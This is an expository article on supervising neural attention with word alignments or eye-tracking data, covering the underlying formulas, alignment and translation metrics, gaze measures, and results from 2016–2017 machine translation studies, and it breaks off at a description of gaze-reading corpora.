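# Supervising attention with word alignments or eye-tracking data, and its effect on accuracy and interpretability

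## Attention weights, word alignments and eye-tracking measures

In language processing, a neural network with attention gives each word of its input a number, the attention weight, which sets how much that word contributes to the next step of the computation. In ordinary training, the network learns whatever weights help with the task. Supervised attention adds a second training objective that pushes the weights towards an outside target. In machine translation, where the method is also called guided alignment, the target is usually a word alignment, a record of which source words correspond to which words of the translation. In text classification, the target has often been the time that human readers spent looking at each word.

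Researchers have supervised attention to improve accuracy and interpretability. A network given good hints about where to look might learn faster or from less data. People often read attention weights as showing what a network relied on, and weights that agree with a linguist's alignment or a reader's gaze look trustworthy. Papers on supervised attention often conflate how trustworthy the weights look with whether they deserve that trust.

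### Attention as a weighted sum

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention to translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier neural systems used two recurrent networks, which read or write a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. The encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and the decoder produced the translation from that vector. Quality dropped sharply on long sentences. To remove this bottleneck, Bahdanau and colleagues kept a vector hⱼ for every source position j and let the decoder compute a new mixture of these vectors for each word it wrote.

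The mixture comes about as follows. Just before writing output word i, the decoder is in a state sᵢ₋₁. A small feed-forward network compares this state with each hⱼ and returns a score eᵢⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weights produce a weighted sum, the context vector cᵢ:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Suppose the three words of a source sentence have scores 0.916, 0.405 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 5, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first position therefore contributes half of the context vector. Every step is differentiable, so translation errors can be backpropagated through the weights to the scoring network, and the system learns how to weight the source positions without being trained on alignments.

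The attention weights in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system looked much like word alignments. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the strong weights ran backwards through the English phrase, as a bilingual reader would expect. But the weights differed from a conventional alignment when it translated "the man" as "l'homme". A conventional alignment links "l'" only to "the", whereas the network put weight on both "the" and "man" when producing the article. This is useful because the form of a French article depends on the noun that follows. The example illustrates the main objection to using alignments as targets, which is that the the weights most useful for translating a word may not be the ones that mark its counterpart.

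Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and built a network, the Transformer, in which attention alone moves information between positions. Each attention computation works with three kinds of vector. A query represents the position that is looking for information, a key represents each position on offer, and a value holds the content that position would supply. The score is the dot product of query and key, and with the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V the whole operation is

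Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. The division matters for training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

A Transformer layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned projections. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of length 64, and the layer concatenates their outputs and projects the result. In cross-attention, the successor to the recurrent attention described above, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. In self-attention, all three come from the same sentence, and in the decoder a mask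 prevents each position from attending to later ones.

The base Transformer computes many sets of attention weights, so "the attention" of the model is ambiguous. Its six decoder layers have 48 cross-attention heads, and the encoder and decoder have another 96 self-attention heads. After several layers of self-attention, the encoder's vector at position j holds information from the rest of the sentence as well as from word j, so a high cross-attention weight on that position is not quite the same as a high weight on the word. This is also true, to a lesser degree, of the recurrent encoder, whose vectors also summarise the words on either side.

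Attention can be simpler outside translation. *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019) reduces most designs to a function that scores the keys and a second function, usually the softmax, that turns the scores into weights. The query is optional. Without one, a text classifier can score each word for its general relevance to the task and produce a single set of weights per text, which is convenient to compare with a record of human reading.

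### Word alignments, aligners and their scores

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as a set of pairs (j, i), each linking position j in the source to position i in the translation. The definition allows any pattern of links. For example, the German compound "Zahnarzttermin" links to both words of "dentist's appointment", and some words link to nothing. Och and Ney acknowledge that correspondence between words is partly a matter of judgment, especially in idioms and free translations.

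Hand alignment is slow, so nearly all alignment targets come from statistical aligners, which need only a large collection of translated sentence pairs. The classic aligners are the IBM models of the early 1990s. The simplest, Model 1, ignores word order and learns a table of word translation probabilities. It starts with a rough table, uses it to estimate how likely each link is in every sentence pair, recomputes the table from those estimates, and repeats. If "maison" often appears opposite "house" while the neighbouring words vary, the probability of that pair rises. Later models also account for position and fertility, the number of words that one word tends to translate into (German "übermorgen" becomes the four words "the day after tomorrow"). A related model, the hidden Markov aligner, makes each link depend on the previous one, because neighbouring words usually have neighbouring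 translations.

Most researchers have used these models through the program GIZA++. According to RWTH Aachen's *GIZA++* page, it originated at a 1999 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, and Franz Josef Och later extended it. In a typical run, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, trained with five iterations each of Model 1, the hidden Markov model, Model 3 and Model 4. They trained once in each translation direction and merged the results, because the models in their basic form allow each word on one side only one partner. Och and Ney explain that keeping only the links found in both directions gives few but reliable links, while keeping all of them gives better coverage but more mistakes. Most systems compromise by starting with the shared links and expanding to neighbouring ones.

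The usual measure of an aligner is the alignment error rate, or AER. Human annotators mark unambiguous links as sure (the set S) and debatable ones as possible (the set P, which includes S). For an automatic alignment A, Och and Ney compute

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose the annotators marked three sure links and one further possible link, and the aligner returned four links, of which two are sure, one is only possible and one is wrong. Then AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3), or about 29%. A lower AER is better. On the debates of the Canadian parliament, with 1.47 million sentence pairs, Och and Ney's best model had an AER of 8.7%, compared with 25.9% for Model 1 and 38.9% for a simple count of how often words occur together.

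The other common aligner, fast_align, is simpler and faster. Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith (2013), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2*, replaced Model 2's position table with a preference for the diagonal, so that a word a third of the way through one sentence tends to link to a word a third of the way through the other. One learned number sets the strength of this preference. On an Arabic-English collection, training took 6 hours of processor time, against 63 for Model 4. Its AER was higher than Model 4's on French-English (16.6% against 10.4%) and slightly lower on Chinese-English (44.1% against 45.8%), yet translation systems built on its alignments scored better in all three language pairs. A better AER therefore does not guarantee better translation, even in older systems that built their translation rules directly from alignments, and there is little reason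 to expect a closer link in a network that uses alignments only to guide training. Because AER differs so much between the two language pairs, a figure also means little outside its own test set.

Most papers on supervised attention in translation measure quality with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed as a cheap stand-in for human judges. It counts how many of the word sequences in a machine translation also occur in one or more human reference translations, for sequences of one to four words. A cap stops repetition from paying off. Against the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" earns two matches out of seven, because no reference contains "the" more than twice. With pₙ as the share of matching sequences of length n over the whole test set, c as the length of the output and r as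 the length of the references,

BLEU = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty BP is 1 when the output is longer than the references and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. The score lies between 0 and 1, though papers usually multiply it by 100. It depends heavily on the test set. In a study by Papineni and colleagues, one human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

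Researchers have since lost confidence in BLEU. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues write in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that BLEU and similar surface scores correlate poorly with human judgments. For most languages they ranked systems with metrics trained on human ratings and with large language models acting as judges, and they left the official ranking to human evaluators. A gain of half a BLEU point in a paper from 2016 or 2019 is therefore weak evidence that readers would have preferred the higher-scoring translations.

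### What an eye tracker records

During reading, the eyes rest on one spot, then jump to another. The rests are called fixations and the jumps saccades. *Feedback beyond accuracy*, a study of eye movements as feedback during reading, reports that a fixation typically lasts about 200 to 250 milliseconds and a saccade 20 to 40. In skilled readers, about a tenth of saccades go backwards. Readers also skip many words.

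Several durations can describe the attention a word received. For example, a reader might fixate on a word for 210 ms, fixate on it again for 150 ms, move on, and later return to it for 240 ms.

| Measure | What it covers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | the first fixation on the word | 210 ms |
| Gaze duration | all fixations before the eyes first leave the word | 360 ms |
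| Total reading time | all fixations on the word, rereading included | 600 ms |
| Mean fixation duration | total reading time divided by the number of fixations | 200 ms |

These definitions follow *OneStop*, a dataset of 360 people reading English, which calls total reading time "total fixation duration" and defines mean fixation duration for fixations in general. The choice of measure affects the training target. Total reading time gives a reread word a large share of the target, while mean fixation duration tends to give a flatter profile because most single fixations last about equally long. According to the methods guide *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, researchers typically compute first fixation and gaze duration only for words that the reader fixated on the first pass. The target still needs a value for the remaining words, and a zero trains the network to ignore them.

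Readers look longer at words that are hard to process. They take longer to retrieve rare words from memory, and *Feedback beyond accuracy* puts the effect of frequency at 30 to 90 ms per word. A reader who can partly predict the next word needs less visual evidence to recognise it and often skips it. Psycholinguists measure predictability with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. *Eye-Tracking Features Masking Transformer Attention in Question-Answering Tasks* (Zhang and Hollenstein, 2024) notes that first fixation duration rises with surprisal. In *TURead*, a dataset of Turkish reading, readers made more first-pass fixations on both longer words and rarer words.

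First fixation duration mostly reflects word recognition. Total reading time also reflects the work of fitting the word into the sentence, according to *A study on surprisal and semantic relatedness for eye-tracking data prediction*, because it includes the time readers spend going back to the word when the sentence does not make sense.

Eye-tracking measures reflect reading effort, which is not the same as a word's relevance to a task. A reader of a film review may linger over a director's unfamiliar surname and pass quickly over "bad", although "bad" determines whether the review is positive. Much of the effort depends on word length and frequency, which a computer can count without an eye tracker. Experiments with gaze therefore need a control that replaces the human target with a random or word-frequency one before researchers can attribute an improvement to anything specifically human.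 Recordings are also scarce. Researchers mostly use a few shared corpora, such as Dundee and ZuCo, which are far smaller than the collections of translated text used to train word aligners.

### The auxiliary loss

A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it did. Supervised attention adds a second term, the auxiliary loss:

L = L_task + λ · D(t, a)

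Here a is the vector of attention weights, t is the target distribution, D measures how far apart they are, and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. If λ were zero, this would be ordinary training. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, used this form for translation, where L_task is the negative log-probability of the correct translation. The target is used only during training, so the trained network can translate new sentences without alignments. Other designs feed human data into the network directly, as Zhang and Hollenstein do when they add gaze values to the attention scores.

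Word alignments and gaze data must first be converted into a distribution over words. An aligner may link a target word to several source words or to none. Liu and colleagues split the weight evenly among the linked source words and give an unlinked target word the links of its nearest linked neighbour. Garg and colleagues also split the weight evenly but leave unlinked words out of the loss. For gaze, the obvious method is to divide the time spent looking at each word by the total for the sentence.

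Three choices of D are common:

- squared error, ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ − tⱼ)²
- cross-entropy, −Σⱼ tⱼ log aⱼ
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σⱼ tⱼ log(tⱼ / aⱼ)

Cross-entropy and KL divergence are nearly the same loss. KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target, −Σⱼ tⱼ log tⱼ. Because the target is fixed, subtracting its entropy changes the loss value but not the gradients. Garg and colleagues rely on this equivalence. The order of the arguments does matter, because if a and t are swapped, KL divergence becomes infinite whenever a word with nonzero attention has a target of zero, and alignment targets are mostly zeros.

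The effect on the network is easiest to see at the scores eⱼ, before the softmax. Since log aⱼ = eⱼ − log Σₖ exp(eₖ) and the target sums to one, the cross-entropy is

−Σⱼ tⱼ eⱼ + log Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Differentiating with respect to eⱼ gives −tⱼ from the first term and exp(eⱼ)/Σₖ exp(eₖ), which equals aⱼ, from the second. The gradient is therefore aⱼ − tⱼ, the attention weight minus the target.

In the earlier example sentence, the attention is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the aligner links the output word to the second source word, the target is (0, 1, 0) and the cross-entropy is −log 0.3, or 1.204 with natural logarithms. The gradient on the scores is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Training moves against the gradient, which raises the second score and lowers the other two. Subtracting the full gradient from the scores would change the attention to roughly (0.28, 0.56, 0.15). In a real network, the scores cannot move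 this freely because they depend on parameters shared with every other sentence.

Gaze gives a softer target than the alignment does, since fixations of 200, 300 and 100 ms on the three words become (0.333, 0.5, 0.167). The KL divergence from the same attention weights is about 0.09, and the gradient is (0.167, −0.2, 0.033), which is much smaller than the alignment's but in the same direction. The cross-entropy is 1.101, only slightly less than for the alignment, but 1.011 of that is the entropy of the target itself, which training cannot reduce. Raw cross-entropy values for alignments and gaze are therefore not comparable.

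Squared error gives a much weaker gradient than cross-entropy when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose the attention is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the target is still the second word. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the second score is −0.99. With squared error, it is only about −0.02, some fifty times weaker, because the softmax multiplies it by the second word's weight of 0.01. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues got better results with cross-entropy, though they did not test the explanation.

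The task loss also contributes a gradient to the same scores. When the attention loss is cross-entropy or KL divergence, the total gradient is the task gradient plus λ(a − t), and training tends to converge where the two terms cancel. If some weight on "man" improves the translation when the network generates "l'", the attention ends up between the weights that minimise the task loss and the aligner's target, and a larger λ moves it closer to the target.

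### Looking right and being right

Three terms from research on explanations are useful for discussing whether supervision makes attention weights more interpretable. A rationale is the set of words that a human annotator marks as the reason for a label, such as the phrases about clean rooms that justify a good cleanliness rating in a hotel review. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, or how well it matches human annotations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how to test faithfulness, and Galassi and colleagues warned that attention could not be considered a reliable means of explanation.

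The auxiliary loss acts directly on plausibility but not on faithfulness. When its target comes from people, a lower value of D means a closer match to human data, which is plausibility almost by definition. Faithfulness does not appear in the formula, since D depends only on the attention weights, while the output depends on the weighted sum of the value vectors. If the encoder spread the same information over every position, so that all the value vectors were equal, the weighted sum would be the same under any weights. Training could then make the attention match a human target perfectly without changing any prediction. Real networks fall short of this extreme, and experiments are needed to determine by how much.

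## Word alignments as training targets in recurrent translation models, 2016 to 2017

In 2016, three groups added an alignment loss to recurrent translation networks of the kind that Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced. Attention in these networks aligned words poorly because the decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses the output word, so the weights cannot depend on that word. After "The president", for example, an English sentence might continue with a verb, a comma or "of", and the network has to set its weights before it chooses among them. A statistical aligner, by contrast, matches words between two complete sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore likened attention to a reordering model, the part of an older translation system that decides which piece of the source to translate next.

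### How badly attention aligned

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tested how closely attention matches hand-made word alignments between Chinese and English. They made a trained network produce the reference translation word by word and linked each output word to the source word with the highest attention weight. The alignment error rate (AER) of these links was 54.6% from Chinese to English and 52.5% from English to Chinese. Conventional aligners have an AER of about 30% on the same data.

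The errors varied widely by word class. In *Target Foresight based Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) later broke down the AER of a similar Chinese-English network by the class of the English word. It was 29% for nouns and 37% for verbs, but 80% for determiners, 84% for prepositions and 92% for punctuation. Function words are hard to predict, and many have no clear counterpart in Chinese, which has no articles. The scoring method also raises the AER because it gives every output word a link, even one that the annotators left unlinked. An overall AER above 50% therefore does not mean that the network attended to the wrong source words for half of the content words.

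Wrong attention weights could still cause translation errors directly. Recurrent systems of the time had vocabularies limited to the 30,000 to 50,000 most frequent words of each language. When the decoder produced the symbol for an unknown word, many systems looked up the source word with the highest attention weight and copied or translated it. Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, worked on eBay product listings, which contain many brand names and model numbers. They replaced numbers and product specifications with placeholders and used attention to put the originals back, so a misplaced weight could insert the wrong number. They also observed that placeholders and unknown words made the attention itself worse, because the attention for each word depends partly on the previous output word, and these symbols give the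 network little information about where to attend next. The resulting translations had jumbled word order and repeated words, especially in long sentences.

Ling, Trancoso and colleagues (2015) had already trained attention to put a high weight on the source word chosen by IBM Model 4, in *Character-based Neural Machine Translation*. They argued that attention takes many passes over the data to learn and has no built-in assumptions about how alignments behave, so it is likely to overfit a small dataset. They compared only character-based with word-based systems and reported no results from training without the alignments, so their scores do not show whether the extra loss helped.

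### From word links to attention targets

When turning links into target distributions, Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, all divided the weight for a word with several links among the linked source words. Ling and colleagues had set no target for such words. Unlinked words were harder to handle. Liu and colleagues' rule gives an unlinked word the link of its nearest linked neighbour, favouring the one on the right if two are equally close, so in a translation from Chinese, the "the" of "the bank" would often inherit the link of "bank".

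Mi and colleagues instead assigned unlinked words to the end-of-sentence symbol. The encoder's vector at that position summarizes the whole sentence, because one of the encoder's two recurrent networks reads from left to right and has read every word by then. This summary may be a reasonable source of information for a function word. None of the papers compared these rules experimentally.

Mi and colleagues also tried softer targets. They placed a Gaussian curve around each link, so that source words near the linked one also received some weight, and then rescaled the weights to sum to one. In their experiments the curve had a standard deviation of 0.5, which leaves about 79% of the weight on the linked word and gives each neighbour about 11%. Neighbouring encoder vectors share much of their content, so a target that gives adjacent words no weight is probably too strict.

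Liu and colleagues compared three losses. Two were squared error and cross-entropy. The third, which they took from Cheng and colleagues, multiplies each attention weight by its target, adds up the products over the whole sentence, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum:

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ

Here i runs over output words and j over source words. This loss penalizes isolated mistakes only lightly because it sums over all the words before taking the logarithm. Suppose a translation has ten words with one link each, and the network puts full weight on nine of the links but only 0.01 on the tenth. The sum is 9.01 instead of 10, and the loss is about 0.10 higher than for a perfect match. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm for each word separately, so the same mistake adds 4.6 to the loss. On the development set, which is used to choose settings, the BLEU scores were 39.4 for squared error,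 39.6 for multiplication and 40.0 for cross-entropy, against 38.7 without supervision. The ranking fits the idea that penalizing confident mistakes heavily improves translation, but the differences are small and each score comes from a single system.

Mi and colleagues minimised the Euclidean distance between the attention weights and their targets, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all the weights of a sentence pair. If d is this distance, its derivative with respect to a single attention weight a with target t is (a − t)/d, and the squares of these derivatives always sum to one. The gradient with respect to the attention weights therefore has the same overall size whether they are far from the target or close to it, and whether the sentence has five words or fifty. The translation loss, by contrast, adds up over the words, so long sentences get relatively weak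 supervision, even though Chen and colleagues found attention least reliable there.

The relative weight of the two losses also varied. Liu and colleagues tuned λ to 0.3 on their large data set and used 1 on a small one, and Mi and colleagues added the two terms without weighting them. Chen and colleagues tried several fixed ratios between the losses, and also a schedule that starts with a heavy alignment loss and cuts its weight by 10% after each pass over the data. About 35% of the initial weight remains after ten passes, and about 12% after twenty.

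### Effects on translation

Liu and colleagues ran their large experiment on 1.8 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, mostly news, with alignments from GIZA++. BLEU rose from 35.3 to 37.8 on the first test set, from 36.0 to 37.6 on the second and from 27.8 to 29.9 on the third. The paper reports an average gain of 2.2 points, though the figures in its table average about 2.1. The supervised network also beat Moses, a standard system of the older phrase-based type, by 2.7 to 4.2 points. The extra loss added almost no computing time, as each training step took about three seconds either way.

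They then repeated the experiment with only 30,000 sentence pairs from the travel domain. Supervision raised BLEU from 35.9 to 40.7 on the test set and from 36.5 to 39.8 on the development set. This closed about half of the test-set gap with Moses, the older system, which still scored higher at 45.1.

Mi and colleagues used about 5 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. They started from a stronger baseline, a network with a very large vocabulary and an added mechanism for tracking which source words it had already translated. Their main measure was (TER − BLEU)/2, where lower is better. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Combining the two scores limits how much a system can gain by adjusting the length of its output to raise BLEU or lower TER. Training with smoothed targets from their best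 aligner improved the average over three test sets from 14.24 to 13.04. An older system based on syntax trees scored 13.36.

Measured by BLEU alone, supervision brought gains of 1.4, 2.3 and 1.2 points on the three test sets, but much of this came from longer output. The unsupervised network's translations were too short, with a brevity penalty of 0.92 on the first test set and 0.89 on the second. Supervision raised these to 0.96 and 0.94. Dividing the reported scores by the penalty leaves the part of BLEU that measures matching word sequences. This part barely changed on the first test set (38.7 before, 38.5 after). It rose by roughly 0.6 on the second and by 1.2 on the third, where the penalty stayed at 0.97. Longer output is a real improvement if the short translations were dropping content, and they seem to have been, because the supervised network added words without noticeably lowering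 the share that matched the references. If so, the gain on the first test set came from translating more of each sentence rather than from choosing better words.

Chen and colleagues used 516,000 English-French sentence pairs from product titles and descriptions. On a test set of 910 titles, guided alignment raised BLEU from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9, depending on the alignment loss and its weight. The two alignment losses scored about equally well. With cross-entropy, weighting the translation and alignment losses equally gave the lowest score of the five settings, while favouring either one gave a higher score. This pattern has no obvious explanation, which suggests that half-point differences between settings are mostly noise.

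On 165,000 sentence pairs of German-English talks, guided alignment raised BLEU by only 0.4 points, from 23.4 to 23.8, and made TER slightly worse (60.8 against 60.1). Chen and colleagues also used the same alignments to cut sentence pairs at punctuation marks into shorter pairs whose words aligned only with each other. Adding these pairs to the training data raised BLEU to 24.1 without any attention loss. With the shorter pairs and a topic label for each talk, adding guided alignment raised BLEU from 24.2 to 24.6 and clearly improved TER.

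It is unclear how much of the improvement in the papers of Mi and Chen came from better copying. Both groups used attention to fill in unknown words, so more accurate attention weights would have raised BLEU even if the network's own word choices had stayed the same. Neither group reports scores without the copying.

### Effects on the alignments

Supervision made attention more like an aligner's output, but it remained less accurate. In Liu and colleagues' large experiment, AER fell from 50.6% to 43.3%, while GIZA++ scored 30.6%. In one training sentence, the unsupervised network linked "following" to the Chinese for "Pinochet" and the final full stop to the word for "in". The supervised network linked both correctly and also handled full stops better in unseen sentences. Mi and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct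 links found. It rose from 45.8 to 51.9, against 76.0 for their best aligner.

Attention is normally computed before the next output word is known, which explains most of the remaining gap in alignment accuracy. *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (Peter, Nix and Ney, 2017) tested this by including that word in the attention computation. Such a network can align existing translations but cannot translate new text, where the next word is unknown. On German-English parliamentary debates, ordinary attention had an alignment error rate (AER) of 38.1%. Adding the alignment loss alone lowered it to 29.8%, and adding both the loss and the extra input lowered it to 19.0%, slightly better than the 21.0% of GIZA++.

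The extra input was much less useful without the alignment loss. When Peter and colleagues trained the whole network on translation alone, the attention weights and source vectors came to encode the next target word. The decoder is trained to predict that word and receives the weights as input, so this was the most direct way to pass it the answer. Freezing the encoder and decoder prevented this but only reduced AER to 33.9%. The result is a reason for caution in reading attention weights as pointers to source words, because they can carry any information that lowers the loss.

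Li and colleagues addressed the same obstacle with a method that also works on new text. Their network first predicts the part of speech of the next word, then uses that prediction to compute attention. On the same 1.8 million sentence pairs that Liu and colleagues had used, this lowered AER from 49.7% to 42.6% and raised development BLEU from 38.7 to 40.6. Both scores are slightly better than those Liu and colleagues reached with an aligner (43.3% and 40.0), though the two groups used different software and the prediction component added 27 million parameters. Predicting the next word's part of speech evidently helped about as much as training on explicit alignments.

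### When the target conflicts with translation

The attention weights that best match a word alignment may not be the best for translation, as with the French article in "l'homme". Chen and colleagues' decaying schedule is one way to handle this difference, since it uses the aligner to guide attention early in training and then relies increasingly on the translation loss. The schedule helped on the talks but not on the product titles. Chen and colleagues assumed that a network can learn to align ordinary speech without guidance more easily than it can align strings of brand names and specifications, which would make continued guidance more useful for the titles.

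Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, describe a trial of the method at a translation company. They trained on 5 million pairs of French and English sentences, with squared error, equal weights for the two losses and alignments from fast_align. For the first five passes over the data, the network with guided alignment was well ahead of the unsupervised one. After that, training was slower when the weight of the alignment loss decayed than when it did not. Crego and colleagues found this intuitive because guided alignment is "in conflict with the attention learning". Their curves are poor evidence of such a conflict, because if the alignment loss had been hindering attention learning, phasing it out should have sped training up. A power outage then ended the comparison. The company's runs normally lasted 18 passes or more, so it is unknown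 whether the early lead would have lasted.

Mi and colleagues gave a stronger demonstration by varying the order of training. They first tuned the encoder and attention on the alignment loss alone, then froze them and trained only the output part of the network to translate. The combined error measure rose from 14.24 to 20.40, and BLEU on the first test set fell from 35.6 to 28.6. Yet this network's attention matched the hand alignments better than the ordinary network's did, with an F1 of 47.4 against 45.8. A network can therefore align words better and still translate much worse. However, the frozen part included the encoder, so the experiment does not establish that the attention weights caused the decline. An encoder that has learned only to tell source words apart for alignment may have lost information about their meaning.

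Training on both losses from the start gave the best translation of the four schedules. It also gave better alignments than tuning on the alignment loss alone (an F1 of 51.0 against 47.9), so the translation loss helped the network to align. The two objectives therefore seem compatible for most words, and a general conflict between them is unlikely. More plausibly, they conflict on a minority of words, such as articles and prepositions, and an encoder needs to learn from both losses.

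Better aligners hardly improved translation, which suggests that the fine detail of the alignments mattered little. Mi and colleagues' best aligner was trained on 67,000 hand-aligned sentences. Using it in place of GIZA++ run in one direction improved the combined measure only from 13.36 to 13.24. Merging both directions of GIZA++, the usual way to improve its alignments, made the result worse, at 13.96. Liu and colleagues found a difference of 0.4 BLEU between GIZA++ and fast_align. Peter and colleagues used their own improved alignments as new targets and also gained 0.4, from 18.4 to 18.8.

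### Why supervision helped, and why less with more data

Liu and colleagues offered three explanations for the gains: the loss prevents overfitting, shortens the training signal's path, and helps the model learn better reordering. They did not test these explanations separately.

The learning curves suggest that supervision acts as regularisation, meaning any constraint that stops a network from fitting accidents of its training data. Without supervision, development BLEU peaked after 150,000 steps and then became unstable. At 80 sentence pairs per step, the network had by then made between six and seven passes over the data, enough for overfitting to be plausible. The supervised network took longer to peak and was steadier until then. Regularisation would also explain why the gain was largest with 30,000 sentence pairs, and why the quality of the aligner mattered so little, since even a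 rough alignment rules out most of the ways attention can go wrong.

The second explanation is that the alignment loss acts directly on the attention weights. The translation loss is computed at the output, so its gradient must pass back through the decoder before it reaches the attention and the encoder, and it often shrinks on the way. Nobody measured the gradients, but this difference would explain the fast early progress that both Liu and colleagues and Crego and colleagues saw. The unsupervised network should eventually catch up, however, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment it never did, so a shorter gradient path cannot be the full explanation.

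Better reordering is the explanation closest to the original motive. Peter and colleagues added random noise to the parameters that compute attention and found that BLEU and alignment accuracy fell together, with correlations above 0.99. This shows that a translation system depends on its attention, at least when the noise is large enough to matter. It is little evidence on whether making reasonably good attention more like an aligner's output improves translation, and the small effect of better aligners suggests that any such improvement soon stops. Word alignments can also be used to train reordering outside attention. *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (2017) describes a network with a separate reordering component that learns from one-to-one word alignments. The component's choices influence the output words less directly than attention does. The design is less flexible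 (it cannot split one source word into two separated words, as French negation requires), but is intended to give better results from sparse data.

A control target that follows only the diagonal, linking each output word to the source word at the same relative position, would have helped to decide between these accounts. It would supply regularisation and a short gradient path but no knowledge of which words correspond. None of the three groups tried one. The nearest substitute is the method of Cheng and colleagues, who used no outside alignments. They trained one network in each translation direction and penalised disagreement between the two sets of attention weights. From Chinese to English, AER fell by 7.1 percentage points, almost exactly as much as with Liu and colleagues' aligner, and BLEU rose by an average of 1.2 points over five test sets. The weights also became more concentrated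 on a few source words. Cohn, Hoang and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model*, built some of the assumptions of the IBM models into attention, such as a preference for similar relative positions. On 44,000 pairs of travel sentences, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 4.77 to 4.56. Much of the benefit of supervision may therefore come from making attention behave like an alignment in general, rather than from information about particular word pairs. The comparison is loose because the groups used different data and software.

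The table sets the gains against the amount of training data. Where a paper used several test sets, the figures are averages.

| Experiment | Sentence pairs | Text | BLEU without alignment loss | BLEU with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30,000 | Chinese-English, travel | 35.9 | 40.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 165,000 | German-English, talks | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 516,000 | English-French, product titles | 18.6 | 20.2 to 20.9 |
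| Peter and colleagues | 1.2 million | German-English, debates (tested on talks) | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.8 million | Chinese-English, news | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Mi and colleagues | 5 million | Chinese-English, news and web | 31.1 | 32.7 |

The claim that the benefit shrinks with more data rests mainly on two experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which the one with sixty times as much data showed less than half the gain. The experiments also differed in other ways, since the travel experiment used short sentences (about nine Chinese words on average) and a higher λ. The pattern is much weaker across the papers. The smallest gain came from one of the smaller collections, and networks trained on parliamentary debates gained 2.4 points when Peter and colleagues tested them on talks. When they trained on talks as well, the gain was 1.0. Unfamiliar text, unusual vocabulary and a shortage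 of examples all seem to make supervision more useful.

There are still good reasons to expect the benefit of alignment supervision to shrink as training data grows. A translation network must learn which words correspond if it is to lower its translation loss, and with millions of examples it can learn most of this without supervision. An aligner trained on the same sentences then adds little. But the training target still contains the aligner's mistakes, along with correct links that do not help in choosing the next word, so the harm from following it does not shrink in the same way. The lower λ on the larger data set fits this account, as does the decaying schedule's success on the talks. Stronger baselines also leave less room for improvement, and later experiments with Transformers started from much stronger ones.

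## Eye-tracking data as training targets in recurrent text models, 2018 to 2020

For translation, a word aligner can supply an attention target for every training sentence. Gaze targets require people to read in front of an eye tracker, and most of the texts researchers want to classify, such as tweets and language learners' essays, have no gaze recordings. Early work on gaze supervision therefore largely used gaze recordings from one set of texts to help train a network on another.

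### The reading corpora

The Dundee corpus contains the eye movements of ten adults who read 20 articles from the newspaper *The Independent* at their own pace. Its English part has 2,368 sentences and just over 50,000 words. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes a second corpus, recorded from 12 native English speakers over four to six hours each. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews and 300 from Wikipedia biographies normally. For another 407 Wikipedia sentences, they had to say whether a particular relation was present, such as a person's employer or an award. They spent less time per sentence on this task than on normal reading of similar text, so gaze depends on the reader's purpose as well as the words.

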